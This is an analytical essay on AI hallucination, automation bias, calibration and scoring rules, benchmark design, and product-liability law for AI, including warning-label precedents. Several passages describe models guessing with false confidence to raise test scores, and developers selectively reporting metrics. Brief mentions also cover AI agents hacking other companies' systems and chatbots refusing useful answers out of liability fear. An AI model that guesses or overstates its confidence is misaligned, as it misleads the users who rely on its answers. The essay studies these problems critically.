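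Physicians using CORA adopted its correct advice in only 64.3% of the cases where they had started with a wrong answer. Calculated from the published counts, CORA's accuracy was about 87.5%, compared with 82.6% for the physicians who checked it, so they would have made fewer mistakes by accepting all of its advice. The instruction to check therefore reduced accuracy in this study, unless the physicians would otherwise have ignored CORA altogether.

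Some professionals are more skeptical of AI than of their colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second radiologist reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or a person. The second radiologists had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong AI opinion as after a wrong human one. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly found.

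People may behave differently in a working clinic than in a test full of planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. Doctors who had the chatbot's help wrote notes nearly indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. That is reassuring about automation bias, but the notes would also have been similar if the doctors had paid little attention to the chatbot's assessments.

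### What helps, and what it costs

Designers can use "cognitive forcing" to make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions with 199 people choosing how to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. One version made participants decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third made them click to request it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, and the benefit went mainly to those who enjoy effortful thinking. A developer that adopted cognitive forcing would therefore make its product safer but less pleasant to use.

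Pesapane recommends a similar habit to radiologists, who should form their own reading before opening the AI's. This is good advice, but doing the whole job first loses much of the time the AI might save. It also isn't enough on its own, since CORA's physicians committed to an answer first and still abandoned correct ones.

People have more reason to check an AI's answers when checking costs less. With a 2% error rate and a $100 loss from each error, a check is worthwhile only if it costs less than $2. A $10 search would exceed that limit, but a link to the exact sentence in a source might not. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research showing that people defer to a machine more as its answers get harder to verify, which suggests that convenience also affects whether people check.

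Explaining an AI's answer does not necessarily make it easy to check. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that biased answers from a model hindered physicians, and that showing them the model's reasoning did not help. *AI Consilium* describes a similar result from Jabbour and colleagues, in which visual explanations did not undo the damage from biased AI recommendations.

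The mammography researchers suggest that vendors tune their software to miss fewer cancers, because readers seemed able to dismiss its false alarms but not to notice its misses. The obvious way to do that is to mark more areas, but this takes up readers' time. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. The researchers therefore want fewer misses without more marks, which requires a more accurate model.

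### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the nearest human takes the blame for a machine's failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the control room operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

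The idea doesn't excuse everyone who fails to check. A lawyer who files an invented case had full control over the filing and could have looked the case up in a minute. The idea applies better to a radiologist whose screening software leaves a tumor unmarked, since the radiologist didn't choose the software's threshold and has seen the software get hundreds of scans right. Bean's participants had even less control, because they lacked the knowledge to judge the answer and couldn't see how the model had misunderstood them.

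The AI Act's oversight duty can't guarantee that the person overseeing a system will catch an error. The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged users and the public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and assigned the most responsibility for addressing those risks to developers and governance bodies. A contract that makes users responsible for checking every answer shifts responsibility from developers to one of the most vulnerable groups.

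## Measuring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

A developer can warn users about doubtful answers if its model attaches a probability to each answer and those probabilities are accurate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this with weather forecasting. Forecasters are well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they predicted a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for other percentages.

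To measure a model's calibration, researchers sort its answers into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 90%, and 75% of them are right. It gives another 40 with an average confidence of 50%, and 55% of those are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points. Their average, weighted by the number of answers, is 11 points, which is called the expected calibration error. This measure doesn't distinguish too much confidence from too little, and it can miss errors that cancel out within a bin.

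### Three calibrated models

A model can have no calibration error and still be wrong often. The following three hypothetical models are all perfectly calibrated. Model A states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. Model B states 90% confidence in half of its answers and 30% in the rest, and its accuracy in each half matches its stated confidence. Model C states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time.

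The Brier score distinguishes them by averaging the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better. Model A's stated probability is off by 0.4 when its answer is right and by 0.6 when it is wrong, so its score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

| Model | Answers that are right | Calibration error | Brier score | Cost to users per 100 answers |
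|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | $2,000 |
| B | 60% | 0 | 0.15 | $1,500 |
| C | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | $1,000 |

The last column is based on an assumed cost of $100 for acting on a wrong answer and $20 for each check. Model A's users check everything. Model B's users check the 50 doubtful answers for $1,000 and lose $500 to five errors in the rest. Model C's users check nothing and lose $1,000 to ten errors.

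Model A's 60% confidence matches its accuracy, but it is the same for every answer, so, like a general disclaimer, it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. Model B is right no more often than Model A, but users can treat its low confidence in half of its answers as a warning to check those.

The Brier score also gives a developer no reason to misstate a model's confidence. If a model states probability *p* and is right with probability *q*, its expected score is

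*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The term (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when the stated probability *p* equals the true probability *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. The term *q*(1 − *q*) is the uncertainty that remains even when *p* equals *q*.

If Model A's developer sets its stated confidence to 90%, its score worsens to 0.33. An honest warning brings the score back to 0.24, while raising reliability to 90% brings it to 0.09. Excessive caution also worsens the score. If Model C's stated confidence were only 60%, its score would double to 0.18.

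A low Brier score doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because *q*(1 − *q*) is also small when a model is nearly always wrong and its confidence is equally low. A model that is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 10% of the time on the rest, with confidence that matches those rates, scores 0.09. This is the same score as Model C's, although the model is right only half the time overall. Anyone comparing models therefore needs to see their accuracy as well.

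### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, put much of the blame for such behavior on how developers test their models.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know." Suppose a model can reliably answer 70 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 70 if it answers "I don't know" to the other 30. If it guesses, it averages 76 points and 24 wrong answers. A developer that wants to lead the rankings will prefer the version that guesses.

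Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for "I don't know." The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide suggested that "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, state it in the test's instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" scores 0. If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

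*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Multiplying this by (1 − *t*), which is positive, leaves *p* − *t*, so answering beats abstaining exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3. Ordinary grading is the same rule with a threshold of zero.

With a 50% threshold, the model that guesses falls from 76 points to 52, while the one that admits when it doesn't know stays at 70. The rule also avoids the Brier score's weakness. At a 75% threshold, Model A would answer nothing and score 0. Model B, with its 90% and 10% answers, would answer half its questions and average 0.3 points, half of Model C's 0.6.

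The penalty can represent how bad a wrong answer is compared with how good a right one is. Ideally it would match the real harm, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the user and the task. They argue that even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the instructions state it. A good model could then answer more questions at a 50% confidence threshold than at a 90% one, and an auditor could check whether its errors fell as the threshold rose.

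They also want these penalties in the popular tests, because developers can ignore a few specialized hallucination tests if dozens of better-known ones reward guessing. This would partly solve the problem of hidden investment, because buyers can at least see how a developer ranks.

#### Whether hallucinations are avoidable

The paper also explains why models produce falsehoods. During pretraining, the first stage of training, models learn to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model right after pretraining will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions, even if the text contains no errors.

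Such a model can still be well calibrated. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the answers they prefer. Some of the overconfidence users see in models may therefore come from choices developers make after pretraining.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model can avoid hallucinating. It could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and reply "I don't know" to everything else. Few people would pay for such a system, but the example weakens any argument in a product liability case that no safer design exists.

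#### Objections to the remedy

Better tests may not be enough if people like confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also says that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, but adds that the people who rate answers during training often prefer fluent, confident ones. A developer could do well on a reformed test and still train its product to sound sure. Customers may share the raters' preference, which a ranking can't change.

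The remedy also depends on a model's confidence tending to be lower when its answer is wrong. A model with the same confidence in every answer can only answer everything or nothing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring treats harmless and dangerous errors alike, and that it suits a single factual question better than a biography that might contain several errors. Letting a model search the web reduces hallucinations, but ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

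### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual knowledge in subjects such as law, health and software, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and scores zero for declining to answer (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Kalai and colleagues propose the same penalties for a 50% confidence threshold.

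Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate." In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, this is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not right, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have admitted that it didn't know.

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
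| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 59% | At most about 77% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 50% | At most about 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% | At most about 68% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% | At most about 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | About 57% | 79% |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives the rates for Opus 5.5, Carbon and Argon. Fable 5.2's rate follows from its accuracy of 79% and its net score of 67, which imply that out of every hundred questions it answered 12 wrong and declined or only partly answered 9.

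The other accuracy figures are upper limits. Fable 5.2, run at different effort settings, takes the top three places on net score. The lowest of those three scores is 64, so no other model can score above 64. Given Carbon's hallucination rate of 11%, this means its accuracy can be at most about 68%. The true figures may be well below these limits, though Astra ranks behind only Fable 5.2 for accuracy.

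A model can have a low hallucination rate because it is cautious, even if it knows little. Artificial Analysis reported that a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the benchmark in September 2026, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Model C, which always answers and is right 90% of the time, would have a rate of 100%, because every response that wasn't right would be a wrong answer rather than a refusal. The rate also counts wrong answers that a model had good reason to think were right, so "guessing" describes some of them only loosely.

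The number of right and wrong answers matters more to a user. Suppose Carbon's accuracy is 60%, which is within its limit. Of 100 questions, it would get 60 right and about 4 wrong, and leave 36 without a full answer. Fable 5.2 gets 79 right and 12 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Fable 5.2's score | Carbon's score, if 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 67 | 56 |
| 3 points | 43 | 47 |
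| 9 points | −29 | 20 |

Users who can't check answers are better off with Carbon when a wrong answer does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Fable 5.2 might abstain more if its instructions stated a harsher penalty for wrong answers, which is why Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to include the threshold.

#### Progress over a year

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, GPT-5 was right on 39% of questions and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave about 49 wrong answers per hundred. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, was right on only 16%, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave about 22 wrong answers per hundred. Gemini 3 Pro had the best net score, at just 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

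By September 2026, Fable 5.1 had reached 67% accuracy and a net score of 43, which implies 24 wrong answers per hundred. Fable 5.2 then halved the number of wrong answers, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy. Fable 5.2 still has a hallucination rate above 50%, so much of the gain came from answering more questions correctly rather than from declining to answer more often. Developers can evidently make their systems more reliable quickly.

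Rankings may also be rewarding caution. The benchmark is one of nine in Artificial Analysis's overall index of model intelligence. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's improved place in the index partly to fewer hallucinations, and Carbon took first place in October. Google could therefore gain publicly from models that guess less, as Kalai and colleagues had hoped. But three weeks later Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places, with hallucination rates above 50%. A model that guesses can still rank high because the benchmark is only one of the nine.

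#### Choosing the best setting

A developer can also choose which results to publish. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a disclaimer in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that the model's technical documentation did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run its tests.

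A model's hallucination rate can depend heavily on its effort setting. Carbon's was 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that the lower figure was the lowest among models that were right at least 45% of the time. A company could advertise its model's best accuracy from one setting beside its lowest hallucination rate from another, even though users couldn't get both at the same setting.

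Independent testing reduces this problem, although developers may still train on the published questions. There is little sign that they did so here, since 86 models' net scores on the benchmark's public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.991) and differed by only 0.2 points on average.

### What users infer from the wording

Well-calibrated internal probabilities don't help users who never see them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested what people infer from a model's text alone. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all far less capable than those of late 2026.

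UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers's university, describes two gaps between models and people. The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well people's confidence in the model does. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each one's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

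In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' usual explanations. These readers' discrimination was about 0.6, compared with about 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities. In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure," "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure." The researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence in that answer.

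| Measure | Model | Model's own confidence | People, usual wording | People, matched wording | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 71% |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 48% |
| | GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | All |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 65% |
| | PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 35% |
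| | GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 | 51% |

Changing a few words therefore closed between a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap, which a general disclaimer couldn't do. The models' answers themselves didn't improve.

The size of the effect is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers filtered the ratings afterward to simulate a chatbot that adapted its wording, so nobody in the experiment used one. They also chose the cutoffs between "not sure," "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, the matched wording closed a little under 40% of each gap for GPT-3.5.

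The experiment probably made people look more overconfident than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o correctly answered 85% of a broad sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but only 63% of those that participants saw. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would have trusted it too much in the experiment.

The broad sample also gives a rough idea of how well a developer could target its warnings. In the earlier example of a system that is right 85% of the time, the developer flagged 20 answers per hundred and caught 12 of the 15 errors. That requires a discrimination score of roughly 0.85 or more. GPT-4o scored 0.85 on the 5,000 questions, so the example is somewhat optimistic for trivia but plausible. Warnings could be less accurate on harder subjects, since GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 scored only 0.78 and 0.73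 on a large set of academic and professional questions.

People also had more confidence in answers with long explanations, but were no better at telling which answers were right. A developer can therefore raise trust by making its model wordier. It may do so unintentionally, since Steyvers and colleagues suggest that people's preference for long, detailed answers shapes models during training.

Matched wording improved people's judgments of the AI but not their own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed with it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Participants could use only their own knowledge, whereas someone at home who reads "I am not sure" can look the answer up.

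## Rules that have led firms to improve products, and proposals for AI

An AI developer may know which of its model's answers are doubtful and still have little reason to flag or improve them. Makers of food, household products and cigarettes have been subject to warning rules for decades, and their responses give some idea of which rules lead firms to change their products. Most of this evidence is weaker than it first looks, because researchers can rarely separate a rule's effect from other changes at the time.

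### Trans fat labels

Artificial trans fat, once common in margarine and baked goods, raises the risk of heart disease. A rule that took effect on January 1, 2006 required American manufacturers to list trans fat content on food labels. *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality* reports that manufacturers then changed many recipes to reduce or remove trans fat. According to *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality*, the average trans fat content of processed foods fell 49% between 2007 and 2011.

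That figure compares one year with another and includes no group of unlabeled foods to show what would have happened if labels hadn't been required. New York City was also restricting trans fat in restaurants during those years, and bad publicity gave manufacturers another reason to drop it.

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies from 11 countries. Labels reduced the trans fat in products by 64.3% and the sodium by 8.9%. The meta-analysis included only studies of actual labeling interventions, not simple surveys, but many did not assign labels at random. The trans fat result comes from just three estimates, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 91%. *Systematic review of dietary trans-fat reduction interventions* found no empirical study that isolated the effect of trans fat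 labels from that of other measures.

Still, labels plausibly have a large effect on manufacturers, and that effect matters more than the one on shoppers. Labels cut people's calorie intake by 6.6% in the pooled studies, but that reduction depends on people reading them. When a manufacturer reduces the trans fat in a recipe, even shoppers who never read labels eat less of it.

Manufacturers seem to have made the easy changes. The senior author, Dariush Mozaffarian, says in Tufts Now's *Front and center* (2018) that trans fat and sodium are additives, which companies may find easier to alter than natural ingredients. The pooled studies showed no significant change in products' calories, saturated fat or sugar, although few of them measured these. American rules also let a company list trans fat as zero if a food has less than 0.5 grams per serving, so someone who eats several servings can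 still consume a fair amount.

Comparing labeled foods with unlabeled ones over the same years isolates a label's effect better, because trends affecting all food cancel out. Bablani, Ni Mhurchu and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for the Health Star Rating, a voluntary label in Australia and New Zealand, in *The impact of voluntary front-of-pack nutrition labelling on packaged food reformulation*. However, companies chose which foods to label, which weakens the comparison. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* suggests that under voluntary schemes companies can label only their healthier or easily improved products, which would explain why studies find a small effect on recipes. It also suggests that mandatory labels are likely to have a larger effect, but Shangguan and colleagues found no consistent difference between mandatory and voluntary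 labels.

Voluntary labels also spread slowly. Ni Mhurchu, Eyles and Choi (2017), in *Effects of a Voluntary Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labelling System on Packaged Food Reformulation*, found star labels on only 5.3% of New Zealand products two years after the scheme began.

### California's Proposition 65

Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people about significant exposure to any of roughly 900 chemicals that the state links to cancer or reproductive harm. The warnings appear in parking garages and on store shelves. The state came close to requiring one for coffee, then exempted it after widespread mockery. Critics say that so many warnings have little effect on people's behavior.

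Polsky and Schwarzman (2020) argue in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* that California's Proposition 65 has its main effect on manufacturers, where the public rarely sees it. Private parties can sue businesses that fail to warn people about exposure to listed chemicals, and they have brought more than 5,000 suits. A company can avoid both the warning and the suit by reducing the chemical below a set level.

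Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) describes a study in which researchers interviewed 32 business leaders. Of these, 78% said the California law had prompted businesses to change their products, and 63% of the manufacturers said it also affected products they sold outside the state. Companies consistently said they would rather remove a chemical than tell customers that a product contains something that causes cancer.

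In interviews, the researchers can ask directly why a company made a change. But the answers depend on memory and candor, and 32 people are too few to give a reliable percentage for business as a whole.

Silent Spring Institute's *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* reports that levels of chemicals in people's bodies fell in California and across the country after the state listed those chemicals. These measurements don't rely on what companies say, but other laws and changes in technology could have caused some of the decline. Comparing California with other states wouldn't show how much the listing contributed, because when a company changes its product everywhere, exposure falls in the other states too.

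The researchers clearly sympathize with the law. Polsky used to litigate Proposition 65 cases for California, and the article openly sets aside the law's faults. Reducing a listed chemical also doesn't always make a product safer. *Informing Californians' Choices and Reducing Chemical Exposures*, from OEHHA, the state agency that runs the program, lists switching to other chemicals among manufacturers' responses, and a substitute may have its own risks.

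The critics and the defenders could both be right. A shampoo maker changes its formula because a cancer warning on the bottle may drive customers to unlabeled brands. A garage owner can't remove car exhaust, and few drivers choose a garage by its signs, so the owner posts a warning as a cheap way to avoid a lawsuit.

### Cigarette warnings

American cigarette companies gained more from their warnings. Rose Cipollone smoked for over 40 years, starting in 1942. In a suit over her death, the tobacco company Liggett argued that the federal laws requiring a warning on each pack barred state-law claims that it should have warned her better.

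In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the first of these laws, from 1965, did not bar such claims, because a required warning does not by itself end a company's other duties. But Congress used broader language in 1969, and the controlling opinion concluded that this later law barred some of them. According to LexPlug's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*, a summary for law students, smokers could no longer sue over a failure to warn or over advertising that undercut the warning, but they could still sue for broken promises, intentional fraud and conspiracy.

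The protection came from Congress's wording and didn't depend on whether smokers understood the warning. The case is therefore a useful example of a notice that gives companies legal immunity. It is poor evidence of how immunity affects a product, because the ruling contains no measurement of how cigarettes would have changed without the immunity. A safe cigarette may also be impossible, whereas a cookie without trans fat is easy to make. Every brand had to carry the warning, so no company could avoid it by making a better product.

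### When a label changes the product

These cases suggest that a label leads a company to improve its product if the label reduces sales and the company can remove it by improving the product. A label that mainly provides legal protection has no such effect. The food and chemical studies moderately support the first claim. The second is based more on reasoning than on measurement.

In an invented example, a developer could raise its system's reliability from 85% to 95% for $6 million a year. It would owe $12 million in damages at the lower level and $4 million at the higher one.

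| Rule | Yearly cost without improving | Yearly cost after improving | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice, full liability | $12 million | $10 million | Improve |
| Notice on every system ends liability and loses no sales | $0 | $6 million | Post the notice |
| Notice only below 95% ends liability but loses $15 million in sales | $15 million | $10 million | Improve |
| Notice only below 95% ends liability and loses $1 million in sales | $1 million | $10 million | Post the notice |

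Even a label that ends liability can lead to a better product, but only if the label would cost the developer more than $10 million in sales. A shampoo maker facing a cancer warning might be in that position. Mexico gives food producers the same incentive. They can avoid front-of-pack warnings by cutting sugar, saturated fat or sodium (Salgado, Pedraza and colleagues, 2025, *Product reformulation in non-alcoholic beverages and foods*).

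The warning "AI can make mistakes" is more like the sign in the garage. Any chatbot can display it, however reliable, and no amount of improvement would make it false. Customers see it on competing products too, so a developer probably loses very few sales by displaying it.

### Which errors the new laws and bills cover

American lawmakers have wavered on whether AI developers should pay for harm. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that included developer liability, state lawmakers turned to transparency in new bills, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Liability returned to the debate in 2026, after AI agents broke into other companies' systems. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that the Trump administration had embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety.

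Most of the new proposals concern what AI agents do to other people's property. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill that would make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from agents.

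The SAFE AI Act would set safety requirements for frontier models, the most capable ones. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the act would impose civil penalties and let states adopt stronger rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This liability rule would do little for someone who believes a chatbot's wrong answer about a tax deadline, because that person is a user, not a third party. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

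In July 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which requires safety reports and outside audits from large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law's definitions closely follow those in California and New York. Those states' laws concern death, serious injury or property damage from a "single incident," as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, and California's applies only to catastrophes that could hurt more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. Small errors spread across a million separate conversations would not meet these definitions.

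The exception is the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley. It would cover financial and reputational injury, so it could help someone in the position of Walters or Moffatt.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main harm covered | Ordinary wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 | Physical, financial, reputational and emotional harm | Yes |
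| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Dangers from frontier models, and their actions against third parties | Mostly no |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Introduced in the Senate | Hacking by AI agents | No |
| CLAIM Act | Draft in the House | Harm to third parties from AI agents | Mostly no |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Catastrophes involving frontier models | No |

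The AI LEAD Act has not advanced beyond introduction, according to PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *AI LEAD Act*. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it would have to be reintroduced.

### Liability that contracts can't waive

Under the AI LEAD Act, a developer could not use its terms to waive users' rights, deny users access to a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit its liability. Courts would not enforce clauses that did so. This would threaten the $100 liability caps and compulsory arbitration in many AI companies' terms, although companies could still argue that a higher cap is reasonable. The bill also defines AI systems as products, which would settle the question *Garcia* left open.

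Under the bill, a developer would be liable for careless design or warnings, broken promises about the product, or a defect that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. The bill normally applies the risk-utility test to design, so a notice under the chat box would be a weak defense. Complying with a safety regulation wouldn't automatically defeat a claim either, so companies wouldn't get the kind of protection that cigarette makers received.

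Developers could still use warnings in other ways. The bill makes a developer strictly liable for a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous," a phrase from the 1965 Second Restatement. The bill doesn't define the phrase, so a court could still apply the old consumer-expectations test, which a notice can help a developer pass. The bill also removes the duty to warn adults about open and obvious risks, and developers could argue that these now include hallucinations.

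One objection to the bill is that it would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier, which Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* says raises questions of fairness. Congress could fix this by limiting the bill to harm that occurs after it becomes law. That would do little to weaken the bill's purpose, since liability can't improve a product that a company has already sold.

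### Refusals, withdrawals and less competition

A more serious objection is that strict liability would make AI less useful. A developer receives only a small part of the value of a good answer but would pay the whole cost of a bad one. Suppose a chatbot's answer to a medical question is worth $10 to the average user and earns the developer 10 cents, but one answer in a thousand causes $1,000 of harm. The expected harm is $1 per answer, so people gain $9 on average. But a developer that pays for the harm loses an average of 90 cents per answer. Unless it can charge for each question, it will do better to refuse to answer.

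Heavy liability nearly drove a useful childhood vaccine off the American market in the 1980s. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court recounted how lawsuits led two of the vaccine's three American makers to leave the market. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. Congress had to create a fund that pays injured people without proof of fault. The suits used several legal theories, so this is evidence about heavy liability in general, and vaccines are unusual because they also protect people who don't buy them.

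There is less evidence for AI. After a complaint, Aesthetify blocked its chatbot from using the German word for "specialist," and OpenAI told noyb that it could block certain answers but not correct the date itself. Both examples suggest that a company under legal pressure may find it easier to block a statement than to make it accurate. But they come from complaints about individual statements and don't show how a developer would respond to liability for all its errors.

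Small companies could suffer most, because a large developer can spread legal costs over a billion users. Under the AI LEAD Act, if a model's developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, a business that builds on the model could owe whatever the developer would have owed. Start-ups would then have good reason to avoid free models from small or foreign developers. The rule would protect victims, but it would also help the largest companies. Nobody seems to have directly measured this effect on AI competition.

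Defenders of strict liability can reply that it covers only defects, and that courts count lost usefulness against a proposed safer design. This reply is valid but incomplete, because a developer can't know in advance how a jury will weigh safety against usefulness, and that uncertainty alone may lead it to refuse.

Negligence, a milder rule than strict liability, may bring much of the same benefit. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence can still push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security. But, as in Hangzhou, matching competitors may be enough to avoid liability.

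Better evidence should come from Europe once the new Product Liability Directive applies. Researchers could ask the same chatbots the same questions from European and American accounts and compare how often they refuse. Differences in other laws would complicate the comparison, but it would support the objection if refusals in Europe rose sharply on health questions and on few others.

### Liability that depends on checking

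Under De Chiara and colleagues' conditional rule, the developer pays only if the user checked the answer, which would give both of them a reason to be careful. Proving that the user checked is difficult in practice. A product could solve this by recording when a user opened a source, ran a test or searched for a second opinion, and by giving the user a copy of the record.

Developers would control that record, and some might keep a poor one or define a check so strictly that few users complete it. A court could discourage this by presuming that the user checked whenever the developer kept no usable log. Users could also get around the rule by clicking on a source without reading it, which a log can't easily distinguish from a real check.

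The rule suits lawyers and other professionals much better than people who can't check, such as patients and the subjects of defamatory answers. A court could require members of the public to do only as much checking as an ordinary person in their position could manage, which would be very little for many medical questions. The log would also reduce privacy, because it would show everything that someone read about their illness or legal trouble.

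### Credit only for warnings that work

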